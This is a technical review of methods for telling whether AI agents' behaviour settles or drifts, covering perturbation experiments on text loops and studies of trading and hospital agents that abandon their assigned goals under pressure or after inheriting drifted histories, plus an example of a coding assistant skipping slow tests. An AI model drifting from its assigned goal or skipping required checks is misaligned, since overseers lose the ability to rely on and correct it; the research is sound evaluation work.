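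Cluster centres can be stable even if the runs only diffuse. In the rating example, clustering would split every large sample at about 3. The last check is therefore to simulate runs with no attractor, using the real starting states, the observed step sizes and the same run length. The analyst compresses and clusters these runs exactly as before, and repeats the simulation a few hundred times. If the real groups are no better separated than the simulated ones, they are not evidence of basins.

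A broad attractor can pass the comparison with diffusion and still contain no separate groups, so an analyst needs a second simulation to claim several attractors rather than one. In this simulation, the analyst draws all the end points from a single bell-shaped distribution whose spread in each direction matches that of the real end points.

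## Does a settled run return after it is disturbed?

Suppose the coding assistant has written about 20 comment lines per hundred lines for the last hundred tasks. It may be rereading a style guide that brings it back to 20, or it may be copying its notes forward almost unchanged and staying at 20 only because nothing has moved it. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases while nobody interferes. But if an engineer edits the notes to ask for 30, the assistant will gradually return towards 20 if it rereads the style guide, and stay near 30 if it only copies its notes.

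### What becomes of a push

Take many copies of one saved state and push half of them by a distance d. In the pulled-back process, every step multiplies each group's average deviation from m by φ. Subtracting one average from the other removes m and leaves

average gap after t steps = dφ^t

At φ = 0.95, the gap halves in about 13.5 steps. In a random walk, the gap stays at d however long the run lasts. A constant drift moves both groups equally, so it doesn't change the gap either.

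A push can also carry a run over the boundary between two basins. Suppose the assistant has attractors at 20 and 45 comment lines, with the boundary at 28 and φ = 0.95 on both sides. A run pushed from 20 to 25 returns towards 20, but a run pushed from 20 to 30 moves towards 45, so the gap grows from 10 towards 25. The table gives the average gap after a push of 10 units. The last row ignores noise, which would carry some copies back over the boundary.

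| Process | At once | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled back, φ = 0.95 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Random walk, with or without constant drift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pushed into another basin | 10 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 23.8 |

The experimenter chooses the size of the push, which makes it easier to tell a pull from a random walk. With 20 copies in each group and a step variance of 1, the gap between the groups at step 10 is 6.0 with a standard error of 0.8 under the pull, and 10.0 with a standard error of 1.0 in the random walk. Without a push, an experimenter watching 40 copies would have to distinguish a variance of 6.6 from one of 10.0, with standard errors of 1.5 and 2.3. Doubling the push doubles the difference between the two gaps without adding noise, as long as the copies stay in the same basin.

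A closing gap between the copies is not enough to show that the run has settled, because the gap also closes in a random walk on the sphere of embeddings or between the ends of a rating scale. The experimenter also has to check that the copies return to a limited region instead of spreading over the whole space.

### Branching a saved run

The full test has five steps.

1. Let the run get past its early phase, then save its full state.
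2. Load the saved state into two groups of copies. Change one group by a known amount and leave the other alone.
3. Give both groups the same new tasks and measure the gap between them at every step.
4. Repeat with pushes of several sizes and in several directions.
5. Repeat from other saved states, since a run may be closer to a boundary at some times than at others.

Small pushes show how strongly an agent is pulled back to its usual behaviour, and large ones show where the edge of the basin lies, beyond which it no longer returns. As the rainforest model showed, that edge can move even if the pull stays the same. The direction of the push also matters, because an agent may be settled in one respect and not in another. For example, the assistant might soon return to its usual comment share but never go back to running the slow tests once it has read in its notes that it can skip them. An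 experimenter can also push an agent in many directions at once by restarting it from a different agent's drifted history.

Reloading a state takes care when the agent has tools, because the external environment must be restored along with the agent's context. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for returning an agent to an earlier point in its work, restores both together and reuses logged replies and tool results instead of generating them again. The alternative is to reset the environment and repeat the saved actions. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and warns that the replay sometimes diverges from the original run, for example because of interface timing. The experimenters retry up to three times and exclude cases in which replay fails. In a stability test, such exclusions could bias the result, because a state that is hard to rebuild may also respond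 unusually to a disturbance.

The disturbance should change only one thing. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares runs that continue from the same task state and differ only in what the agent observes: current information, information from an earlier state, or none. A consistent difference between the groups must then come from the altered observation.

### Inserting text halfway through a loop

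Kaplanski's preprint of April 2026 measures how text loops respond to a disturbance. In the main experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps in a growing transcript limited to the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, the program replaced the model's reply with a piece of outside text, and the model then wrote 14 more replies. Kaplanski tried eight insert lengths from 20 to 400 tokens, with 200 runs for each (four from each of 50 opening texts) and 200 undisturbed runs for comparison.

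A disturbed run and its undisturbed partner share only the opening text, so they have already been separating for 15 steps when the insert arrives. Branching at step 15 instead would remove that early separation and lower the stochastic floor, so detecting an effect would take fewer runs.

He sorted the last 4,000 characters of each transcript into 12 k-means clusters, which he treats as basins, and counted four things.

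- *Raw switching* is the share of disturbed runs that finish in a different cluster from their undisturbed partner. (His formal definition compares the run with its own earlier cluster, but his results use the partner.)
- *Net switching* is raw switching minus the stochastic floor.
- *Source-basin escape* is the share of runs that change cluster at the insert and finish outside the cluster they were in just before it.
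- *Persistence in the new basin* is the share that change cluster at the insert and finish in the cluster they entered.

| Insert (tokens) | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Persistence in the new basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

The floor was 34.7%. Kaplanski gives a 95% interval of 31.0% to 38.6%, which is too narrow because his 600 pairs are 300 pairs counted in both orders, and many of them share a run with another pair.

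Raw switching reaches 50% at about 40 tokens, but for a loop with a floor of 35%, that is a rise of only 15 points. The estimate is also rough, with an interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the opening texts fall into only five families, which responded differently. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, raw switching for philosophical openings rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200, while for emotional openings it never exceeded 40%.

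Net switching, by contrast, understates the effect. The floor is 34.7%, so net switching can't exceed 65.3 points even if the insert redirects every run. If the insert redirects a share e of runs away from their partner's cluster and the rest switch at the chance rate, raw switching is e + (1 − e) × 0.347. A raw value of 67% then gives e = 0.49. On that simple model, the 400-token insert redirected about half of the runs, although net switching was only 32 points.

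### Where the disturbed runs went

At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the insert. By the end, 32 of these were in the cluster they had entered, 13 were back in their original cluster and 24 were in some other cluster. So most of the runs that didn't stay in the new cluster hadn't returned to their original one. A natural comparison would be how often undisturbed runs are in the same cluster at steps 14 and 29. As a rough substitute, 65% of pairs of undisturbed runs finished in the same cluster, while only 19% of the runs that changed cluster at the insert returned to their original one.

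Many of the other runs also finished in a different cluster from their partners. The raw switching rate of 67% corresponds to 134 runs, and at least 65 of these had not changed cluster at the insert. Sampling randomness accounts for some of them, and the insert may have acted slowly on others. Kaplanski's plots of distance from the position before the insert suggest such a slow effect, because in growing transcripts the distance increased gradually after the insert, whereas dφ^t predicts a jump that then shrinks.

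A change of cluster may not mean that the run has left an attractor. A separate model that read sample texts described the clusters in this loop as styles, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial. A density-based method, which does not need the number of clusters set in advance, found only two in the undisturbed continuation loop. Kaplanski accepts that a switch among his 12 clusters can be movement within one large basin. The measured persistence at 400 tokens also depends on the clustering. It was 10% with four clusters, 16% with twelve and 39.5% with the density-based method.

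Each experiment also needs its own floor. In a smaller experiment with 50 runs per condition, unrelated text produced raw switching of 18% and 24%, compared with 54% for inserts of the main kind. The 18% and 24% are below the main experiment's 34.7% floor, even though disturbed runs should differ from their partners at least about as often as undisturbed runs. The smaller experiments list 0% for undisturbed runs, but that can't be a stochastic floor either, because the same kind of loop had a floor of 34.7% in the main experiment.

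This matters most for a loop in which two roles held a dialogue. Raw switching was 62% with five tokens of unrelated text and 58% with 400, so it showed no sign of rising with the length of the insert. Kaplanski reads this as sensitivity to very small disturbances, but a high baseline rate of switching would produce the same result. He also found that switching fell from 78% for inserts at step 15 to 52% for inserts at step 25, and suggests that the basin's pull had become stronger. However, the later insert left only four steps for a difference to develop, so the fall doesn't show that the pull had changed.

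### When the disturbance replaces the state

In two other loops, one that paraphrased a text and one that summarised and negated it, each new text replaced everything before it. Text inserted at step 15 therefore became the entire next input, so the state switched at that step regardless of how the model would have responded.

Kaplanski compared this with a version in which the model saw the insert for one step but carried forward its own reply instead of the insert. The table shows raw switching in 50 runs per condition.

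| Loop | Insert (tokens) | Insert stays in the state | Insert shown once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, growing transcript | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continuation, growing transcript | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, latest text only | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, latest text only | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, latest text only | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, latest text only | 200 | 92% | 12% |

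The difference is 60 to 80 points in the loops that keep only the latest text and 14 to 34 points in the growing transcript. Most of the apparent fragility of the first two loops therefore comes from their context-update rule. It is unclear whether the insert causes the remaining 12–32%, because these loops have no usable floor.

Overwriting a run replaces its whole text, which amounts to restarting the loop from a different text. The run could come back only if the loop drew texts on all subjects into one region, and the high rates after 14 further steps show that it doesn't. This fits Kaplanski's observation that clusters in the paraphrasing loop follow the subject of the opening text. But the overwritten runs can't show how well the loop resists a disturbance that leaves its earlier text in place.

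Agents that periodically replace their history with a summary have the same weakness. A false statement that gets into the summary becomes part of the state, and the text that could have contradicted it may be gone.

### Does a shorter memory bring runs back?

When Kaplanski repeated the main experiment without deleting any text, source-basin escape passed 50% with inserts of near 400 tokens and was between 74% and 79% with inserts of 1,500 tokens or more. With the 12,000-character memory, he reports about 36% escape for 400-token inserts. That figure conflicts with his own counts, in which only 69 runs (34.5%) changed cluster at the insert and 56 of those (28% of all runs) finished outside their original cluster. The table uses the counts, and its last column is calculated from the other columns.

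| Memory and insert | Changed cluster at the insert | Source-basin escape | Persistence in the new basin | Of those that changed, back in the original cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 characters, 400 tokens | 35% | 28% | 16% | 19% |
| Full history, 200 tokens | 41% | 31% | 18% | 24% |
| Full history, 400 tokens | 68% | 53% | 29% | 22% |
| Full history, 1,000 tokens | 90% | 69% | 41% | 23% |
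| Full history, 1,500 tokens | 94% | 79% | 51% | 16% |
| Full history, 2,000 tokens | 96% | 74% | 32% | 23% |
| Full history, 3,000 tokens | 96% | 78% | 41% | 19% |

Kaplanski says the model goes back to its natural basin because the shorter memory loses the insert within 10 to 15 steps. His figures don't support this for a 400-token insert, which is about 1,600 characters long. The 14 replies after it add another 8,400 to 9,400 characters, so the most recent 12,000 characters still contain the whole insert at the last step. The program has mostly deleted text from before the insert, which should make a return harder.

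The first column is a bigger problem. By step 15 the program had deleted nothing in either experiment, so runs with the same insert should have changed cluster equally often, but the rates were 35% and 68%. One possible cause is that the clusters differ between the experiments, since refitting can change the results a lot. When Kaplanski refitted the clusters to include longer versions of the full-history runs, persistence at 1,500 tokens fell from 51% to 19% at the same step. Sorting both experiments into one shared set of clusters would show how much of the contrast between short and full memory remains.

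Among runs that changed cluster, the share that returned hardly varies with memory or insert size. The growth in source-basin escape comes almost entirely from the immediate jump to another cluster, and much of that jump is an artifact of the measurement. A 1,000-token insert fills the entire 4,000-character window, so the cluster at step 15 is based only on the inserted text.

### A dip that depended on the horizon

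With full history, persistence rises to 51% at 1,500 tokens but drops to 32% at 2,000, then recovers to 41% at 3,000. This might suggest that pushes of a certain size move runs into a region where they cannot stay.

Kaplanski measured the dip as the 2,000-token value minus the average of its two neighbours, and continued the same runs from step 29 to step 79. With the original clusters, the dip shrank by 73%, from −14.3 points to −3.9. Nearly all the change came from the 2,000-token runs, whose persistence rose from 31% to 46%. Persistence can rise over time because it compares only the cluster at the insert with the cluster at the end, regardless of whether the run left in between.

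The size of the dip also depended on the timing of the earlier reading. Recording the new cluster three steps later, when the window contained some of the model's own replies, cut the dip at step 29 by about half. These checks make it unwise to treat the dip as a real feature of the basins, but they don't establish that it disappears, because the 95% interval at step 79 (−15.8 to +6.8 points) still includes the original value. Kaplanski also notes that he designed the longer runs after seeing the dip.

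The study's evidence is limited. It is a single-author preprint, and nearly all its numbers come from gpt-4o-mini. The broad differences between loops also appeared in gpt-4.1-nano, a second model from the same company, but the author did not repeat the measurements of the floor, persistence or memory length on that model. None of the loops had tools or a task to complete. He has released the trajectories, so other researchers can recompute the rates with different clusters without paying for new runs.

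### Attraction or forgetting?

If an agent's behaviour clearly returns to its earlier level after an inserted message leaves its memory, the run may be settled, or the message may never have changed the part of the agent that drifts. Suppose the coding assistant's comment share follows its notes, and the notes drift as a random walk. A colleague writes "comment every line" in the conversation, and the share jumps from 20 to 40 percent. A few tasks later, the message drops out of the visible context and the share falls back to 20 percent. It falls back because the message never changed the notes, even though nothing pulls the notes towards 20 percent. If the colleague had changed the notes instead, the share would have stayed at 40 percent.

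An agent may return to its earlier level after a disturbance because it has forgotten the disturbance, or because an attractor draws it to the same region from different starting points. To tell which, an experimenter can disturb several copies whose levels already differ, say at 12, 20 and 28 comment lines. If each copy goes back to its own level, the agent has only forgotten the disturbance, but if they all approach 20, an attractor is drawing them there.

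The timing of the return also helps distinguish a pull from forgetting. A pull acts from the first step, so the gap shrinks gradually while the inserted text is still in memory. If forgetting causes the return, most of it happens when the text leaves memory, and a longer memory delays it. The experimenter can also delete the inserted text after one step. In a growing transcript, the replies the model wrote under its influence remain, so a run that still returns has recovered from at least their effect. In Jaca and colleagues' test with intermediate context lengths, by contrast, the altered prompt had left no trace in the text, so there was nothing to recover from.

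A run that doesn't return to its earlier pattern is just as hard to interpret. With full history, a 1,500-token insert still makes up about a quarter of the transcript at the end of a 30-step run. The model may have entered a new basin, or it may be continuing a text that contains a lot of outside material. Removing the insert at that point and running the loop further would help distinguish these possibilities.

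The place where a change is stored also limits how far anyone can correct it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proves a simple bound on this. If D is the set of features in which an agent has drifted from a reference state, and P is the set of features that prompts can change, then

share of the drift that prompting can undo ≤ |P ∩ D| / |D|

If the assistant has drifted in ten features and prompts can affect three of them, prompting can undo at most 30% of the drift. Kaplanski points out that a loop with a short memory soon loses corrections as well as disturbances. If an engineer tells the assistant to stop skipping tests, it may comply for a day, then skip them again once the message has dropped out of its memory and it rereads the old line in its notes.

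## What has been measured in agents with goals, tools and memory?

An agent with an assigned goal usually receives that goal again with every input, so the goal could work like the coding assistant's style guide and keep bringing behaviour back to one level. Experiments show that these agents' behaviour often changes during a long run. Few of the experiments can show whether it settles, because most report average scores or final results and don't track how far apart separate runs become. In the most informative experiments, an agent takes over a task that has already gone wrong. Some models then return to the assigned goal, and others continue in the direction of the history they were given.

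### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the portfolio of a simulated hedge fund. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent can look up companies' emissions and buy or sell stocks. Its standing instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. The companies with fast-growing stocks have high emissions, so the agent can't pursue both goals. For 30 steps, it receives emails and news articles that contain arguments for the other goal but no orders to change.

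The main score compares the agent with a baseline agent that has the same goal but faces no pressure:

drift score = baseline's share of budget in goal-aligned stocks − tested agent's share

If the baseline puts 80% of its budget into aligned stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. Negative differences count as 0. The researchers averaged the score over 20 seeds, which determine the messages the agent sees.

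All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with scores above 0.9, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was low emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of this drift.

Arike and colleagues call the drift bidirectional, meaning that the pressure works whichever goal the agent has. Within a run, the score measures only movement away from the goal, so it can't show whether an agent is moving steadily away or wandering in both directions.

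Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with the profit goal, 10 seeds and newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, all of these models stayed at zero drift for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The lack of drift doesn't show whether the agents would return to the goal after straying or whether nothing has made them stray yet.

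### What the drift scores hide

The score in the original study is cumulative. Its value at step 20 covers all the money available up to that step, which distorts when any change appears to happen. Suppose the budget is the same every quarter, the agent never sells, and the baseline always buys aligned stocks. An agent that buys the right stocks for 10 quarters and then only the wrong ones scores 0 at step 10, 0.5 at step 20 and 0.67 at step 30. The switch was sudden, but the curve looks like a gradual approach to a plateau. An agent that buys only the wrong stocks for 10 quarters and then only the right ones still scores 0.33 at step 30.

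Counting negative differences as 0 can also raise the average score when the runs spread further apart, even if they move in no particular direction. If the differences between tested and baseline runs are normally distributed around zero, the average score is about 0.4 times their standard deviation, so it rises with the spread. Reporting the signed difference and its variance at every step would separate diffusive drift from directed drift.

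Menon and colleagues replaced this score with one that depends only on the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

An agent with 70% of its money in aligned stocks, 20% in misaligned ones and 10% unspent scores 0.25. This score can return to zero, so it can show a recovery. In quarters when the agent can't invest, the program repeats the last value, which adds short flat stretches that give no information about stability.

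Once an agent has begun to favour the wrong stocks, the simulation also sends it articles that praise the new strategy. Arike and colleagues included these articles to make the drift persist. An agent that stays with the wrong goal may therefore be responding to the continued praise, so its persistence is weak evidence that the agent itself has a second attractor.

Neither study analyses how the spread between runs grows with time, but the newer one plots the standard error across runs at each step. For 10 runs, multiplying the standard error by √10 gives the standard deviation. However, each seed changes the messages and the available stocks, so this spread reflects both differences in input and sampling randomness. Running each seed several times would separate the two.

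### Taking over after things have gone wrong

In another test from the original study, the agent must first pursue profit for a set number of steps, then notice that the fund has reached a target size and spend the last 10 steps minimising emissions. It starts this second task far from its goal, with more than 95% of its portfolio in the wrong stocks and a transcript full of decisions that served profit.

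Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases followed the new goal even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, which took over 90,000 tokens. Its drift score for purchases was zero in all 240 such runs, including those with added pressure, the longest of which exceeded 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, as expected if larger displacements are harder to recover from. However, a longer first phase adds both contrary examples and transcript length, so this comparison alone can't separate their effects.

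Arike and colleagues scored purchases and sales separately. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but the longer the first phase had lasted, the more of the old stocks it failed to sell. Its purchases matched the goal again but its portfolio did not, so whether an analyst counted the agent as recovered would depend on which one they measured.

The newer study, by Menon and colleagues, is closer to the restart protocol described earlier. They took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the profit goal, gave the run's history to each newer model, and let that model continue for 10 steps under the same pressure. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions for 32 steps and was then supposed to pursue profit for 10 steps before the newer model took over. They also built a hospital task in which the agent must place insured patients ahead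 of uninsured ones while messages urge it to put the sickest first. They used 10 seeds for the trading task and 5 for the hospital task.

| Model | Trading, after a drifted run | Trading, after 32 steps on the other goal | Hospital, after a drifted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned | Returned | Returned |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned | Not consistently | Returned |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Returned |
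| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Returned |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | Returned |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drift mostly grew | Not consistently | Returned |
| Qwen3-235B | Drift mostly grew | Not consistently | Some drift remained |

Menon and colleagues describe these outcomes model by model instead of counting recovered runs, so the table can't give recovery rates. They report that most models' runs differed considerably after the takeover. In the trading task, an average score halfway between the two goals could therefore come from runs that all recovered partly, or from a mix of runs that recovered fully and runs that didn't.

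The results for GPT-5.1 are the best evidence here of a return to an assigned goal. It returned after two quite different trading histories, even though the pressure continued, and it also recovered in the hospital setting. The evidence against the other models is harder to interpret because 10 steps is a short time. With the earlier example's φ of 0.95, 60% of a displacement would remain after 10 steps, so a slow return would look like a failure. But slowness can't explain the results for Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model in the first trading test, because they mostly moved further from the goal.

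All 10 seeds in that test begin from the same drifted run, so they show how the outcome varies with later events but not with the starting state, and they can't be used to measure the size of a basin. The takeover also changes the model, and a history written by GPT-4o-mini may contain decisions the new model would never have made by itself. Restarting each model from its own drifted runs would be more relevant to an agent that works alone, though most of these models would first need stronger pressure to make them drift.

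Prompt wording also affected recovery. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told that the goal applied to the whole budget, including money already invested. With a less explicit prompt, it often wrote as if it was following the goal, but some drift remained. Such an agent may have settled on a different reading of its instructions.

Menon and colleagues suggest that recovery in the hospital may have been easier because the task is simpler. Turnover may also have helped. Up to four patients leave the queue at every step, which removes any earlier mistakes in placing them, whereas a badly chosen stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. If so, part of the recovery comes from the environment and would happen even without a pull in the agent.

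### Does the goal hold the agent, or its own history?

An experimenter can test whether an agent's instructions are what keep its behaviour stable by changing the goal and leaving the history alone. If they are, the agent should switch to the new goal. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal and ran 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

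Those two models had also shown no drift in the 30-step pressure test. Their failure to switch makes that result much weaker evidence that the goal kept their behaviour steady, because they may have been repeating their own earlier behaviour. The messages after the change also argued for profit, which may have kept the models from switching too.

Almost every run in this test followed one goal or the other completely. The task left little room for anything in between, because the two goals were opposed and the rules required investing everything, so the split may not show two attractors.

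Arike and colleagues had earlier tried to separate the effect of a history's length from that of its content. When they replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, the scores rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents imitate their history. But an agent that copies random strings can't use its tools, so it gets a high drift score even if it doesn't prefer the wrong goal. Most of the correlations with the original results were also not statistically significant.

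They also had their strongest and weakest models continue from each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some wrong stocks after GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the models remained. The model and the history both seem to matter, which is a reason to restart several models from several histories rather than compare models on a single history.

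### Memory that an agent writes for itself

The trading agents can change their portfolios, but they don't write notes that later sessions load. In agents that do, drift can also build up in the notes, and the earlier results measure this only partly. The notebook that lost 86 notes was a single case over 50 sessions, and the WebShop comparison used only the final scores of playbooks from two runs. Neither result shows how the distance between copies grows from session to session, or whether an altered notebook returns to its earlier content.

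The takeover experiments suggest a direct test. An experimenter could start 20 copies of an agent with the same notebook, give them the same tasks and ask them the same probe questions after every session to see whether their answers keep spreading apart. Late in the run, the experimenter could swap the notebooks of two copies to find out where the difference between them is stored. If each copy takes on the other's behaviour, the difference is stored in the notes. If each copy later returns to its own earlier behaviour while still using the new notes, something outside the notes is restoring it.

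### Do longer runs end further apart?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much repeated attempts at the same task differ. In their coding experiment, agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, 30 times each. A run could contain up to 250 messages, and the observable was which unit tests the finished code passed. They divided the error into a consistent part, the squared bias, and an inconsistent part, the variance, and calculated

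error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a single test that passes in a share p of the runs, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to total error is p. A test that always fails scores 0, and one that passes in 27 of 30 runs scores 0.9. Over many tests, the ratio is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests that fail more often. A high value means another attempt would often have avoided the failure.

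Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on tasks that took more actions. Within a task, runs with more actions than the median also had higher error-incoherence than runs with fewer, although the two groups had similar scores. On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence was higher when the model reasoned for longer. For open-ended safety questions, they embedded 30 answers per question and found that the embeddings varied more when the model had reasoned for longer.

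Accumulating random steps would produce these results, but so would other processes. Harder tasks need more actions and also leave more room for luck. Comparing runs of the same task removes that explanation, but a run that makes a mistake may need extra actions to deal with it, so the divergence could be causing the length. Length also seems not to be the only cause, because error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the reasoning budget on multiple-choice questions.

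Each run is measured only once, at its end, which is the main limitation for telling settling from wandering. Comparing the ends of short and long runs doesn't show how the same set of runs changes over time. Running the unit tests on the code after every action would provide repeated measurements of each run, but pass-or-fail results are scored 0 or 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.25.

Hägele and colleagues did follow error step by step in one experiment. They trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves a point towards the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl. They ran the networks from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps and found that error-incoherence rose over the steps and levelled off at a lower value in the smaller networks. But this measure can rise even as the runs move closer together. If squared bias falls from 100 to 1 while variance falls from 10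 to 5, error-incoherence rises from 9% to 83%. The networks always chose the most likely token, so the spread comes from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

### Drift curves that come from assumptions

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific figures for the timing of drift, which come from a simulation. It modelled 847 workflows, with a median length of 127 interactions, in which several agents shared a business task. Rath combined 12 measures, such as the similarity of outputs, the choice of tools and agreement between agents, into a stability index from 0 to 1. The index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and half of these first drops came between interactions 52 and 114. The index declined by 0.08 per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400.

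These numbers follow from how the simulation models agents, so an operator can't use them to predict when a deployed agent will start to drift or whether its drift will speed up. The paper's method section describes simulated time, though some of its wording elsewhere, such as a reference to observation windows of up to 18 months, could suggest field data.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. The index is a weighted average of four groups of measures, and Rath reports that the fastest-declining group lost 46% over 500 interactions, so the index should lose at most 0.46. But the two quoted rates imply a loss of 0.16 in the first 100 interactions and 0.38 between 300 and 400, which already adds up to 0.54. This may be because the later rate comes only from the longer workflows, which may have declined faster from the beginning.

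Even real measurements of this index would not show on their own whether behaviour settles into a bounded pattern or drifts at random. The index compares current behaviour with the first 20 interactions, so it would fall whether agents were wandering, drifting in one direction or moving to a new stable pattern. Rath leaves open whether agents eventually reach a new equilibrium.

A different model assumes that they do. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe agents that work under explicit rules, with procedures for recovering from violations. They combine rule-breaking and changes in the mix of actions into a drift score D between 0 and 1, and assume that it follows

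dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α pushes drift up, γ pulls it back in proportion to its size, and σ sets the strength of the random noise dW. This is the continuous-time form of the pulled-back process, with a resting level of α/γ and φ = e^(−γ) per unit of time. If γ were zero, D would be a random walk with directed drift. The theorem that D settles requires γ to be positive, which an experiment would have to establish.

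The design rule they derive, that γ should be larger than α to keep average drift below 1, is weak. D can't exceed 1 by definition, and an agent with α = 0.09 and γ = 0.10 would satisfy the rule while settling at 0.9, close to the worst possible score. A useful rule would require α/γ to be well below 1.

The paper's main experiment tested whether two agents fail together on a mission, not whether one agent's drift returns to a resting level. In 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program scored whether each had kept its contract. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this association. The results suggest caution when measuring between-run dispersion. Copies of one model may stay close together because they share weaknesses, even if nothing is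 pulling them back to a resting level.

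## How long must a run be?

A pull towards a resting level takes time to show, so in a short run a settled agent can look like a wandering one. The more slowly the agent corrects itself, the longer the run must be. The usual estimate of the correction speed is unreliable in short runs and tends to be too high, which makes random walks look as if something were pulling them back.

### Counting in relaxation times

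In the pulled-back process, a share φ^t of any deviation remains after t steps. At the relaxation time τ this share is 1/e, or about 37%. Taking logarithms of φ^τ = e^(−1) gives τ ln φ = −1, so

τ = −1/ln φ

This is 19.5 steps at φ = 0.95 and 99.5 steps at φ = 0.99. If the coding assistant corrects a hundredth of its deviation per task instead of a twentieth, an experimenter needs a run about five times as long to see the same thing.

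The table shows what happens to many copies that start from one state, when φ is close to 1.

| Length of run, in relaxation times | Share of the starting distance from m that remains | Variance across copies, as a share of a random walk's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 63% |
| 1 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |

After a quarter of a relaxation time, bounded behaviour and random drift are hard to tell apart without many copies. After three relaxation times, their spreads differ by a factor of six and the starting point hardly matters, but the bounded spread has not been level for long. Five relaxation times is a reasonable minimum, or about 100 steps at φ = 0.95 and 500 at φ = 0.99.

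A single run must be even longer, because neighbouring readings are strongly correlated. With φ = 0.95 and a step variance of 1, the average of an n-step run estimates m with a standard error of about 20/√n. For 400 steps the standard error is 1.0, about the same as ten independent readings would give.

Nobody knows φ before the experiment, so the analyst has to estimate it from the same runs, and short runs cause the most problems in this estimation.

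### Why a short random walk seems to be pulled back

The usual method is to fit the line change = a + b × level and take φ = 1 + b. In a random walk the true b is 0, but the fitted b is negative on average because the fit measures each level relative to the run's own average. The highest reading in a run can only be followed by a lower one, and the lowest by a higher one, so high levels tend to be followed by falls and low levels by rises.

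The effect is largest in the shortest runs. Suppose there are only three readings, with a change of c₁ between the first two and c₂ between the last two. This gives two pairs of level and change, and the line through them has the slope

b = (c₂ − c₁)/c₁ = c₂/c₁ − 1

In a random walk, c₂ is equally likely to have the same sign as c₁ or the opposite sign. Half of all three-reading random walks therefore give a slope below −1, which an analyst could mistake for a complete return to the resting level within one step.

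For longer series there is an approximate formula, which van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias*, traces to work by Kendall and by Marriott and Pope in 1954. With n pairs, the estimate of φ is off by about

−(1 + 3φ)/n

Part of this, −2φ/n, would remain even if the analyst knew the resting level. The rest, −(1 + φ)/n, comes from fitting the intercept a. Van Giersbergen shows that adding a time trend to the fit doubles this second part, so at φ = 1 the total changes from −4/n to −6/n. Including a trend to allow for directed drift therefore makes the spurious pull stronger.

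The formula holds for long series but can be well off when φ is near 1, as it is for random walks, so simulation is a safer guide for these. Kiviet and Phillips (2003), in *Moment approximation for least squares estimators in dynamic regression models*, fitted a line with an intercept to 100,000 simulated random walks of each length. The last three rows below show their results for walks with a constant drift of a tenth of the standard deviation of one step. The first row is an exact calculation for a walk with no drift and steps drawn from a bell curve.

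| Pairs of level and change | Average slope b in a random walk | Relaxation time that this slope implies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.53 | 1.3 steps |
| 20 | −0.22 | 4.0 steps |
| 40 | −0.11 | 8.3 steps |
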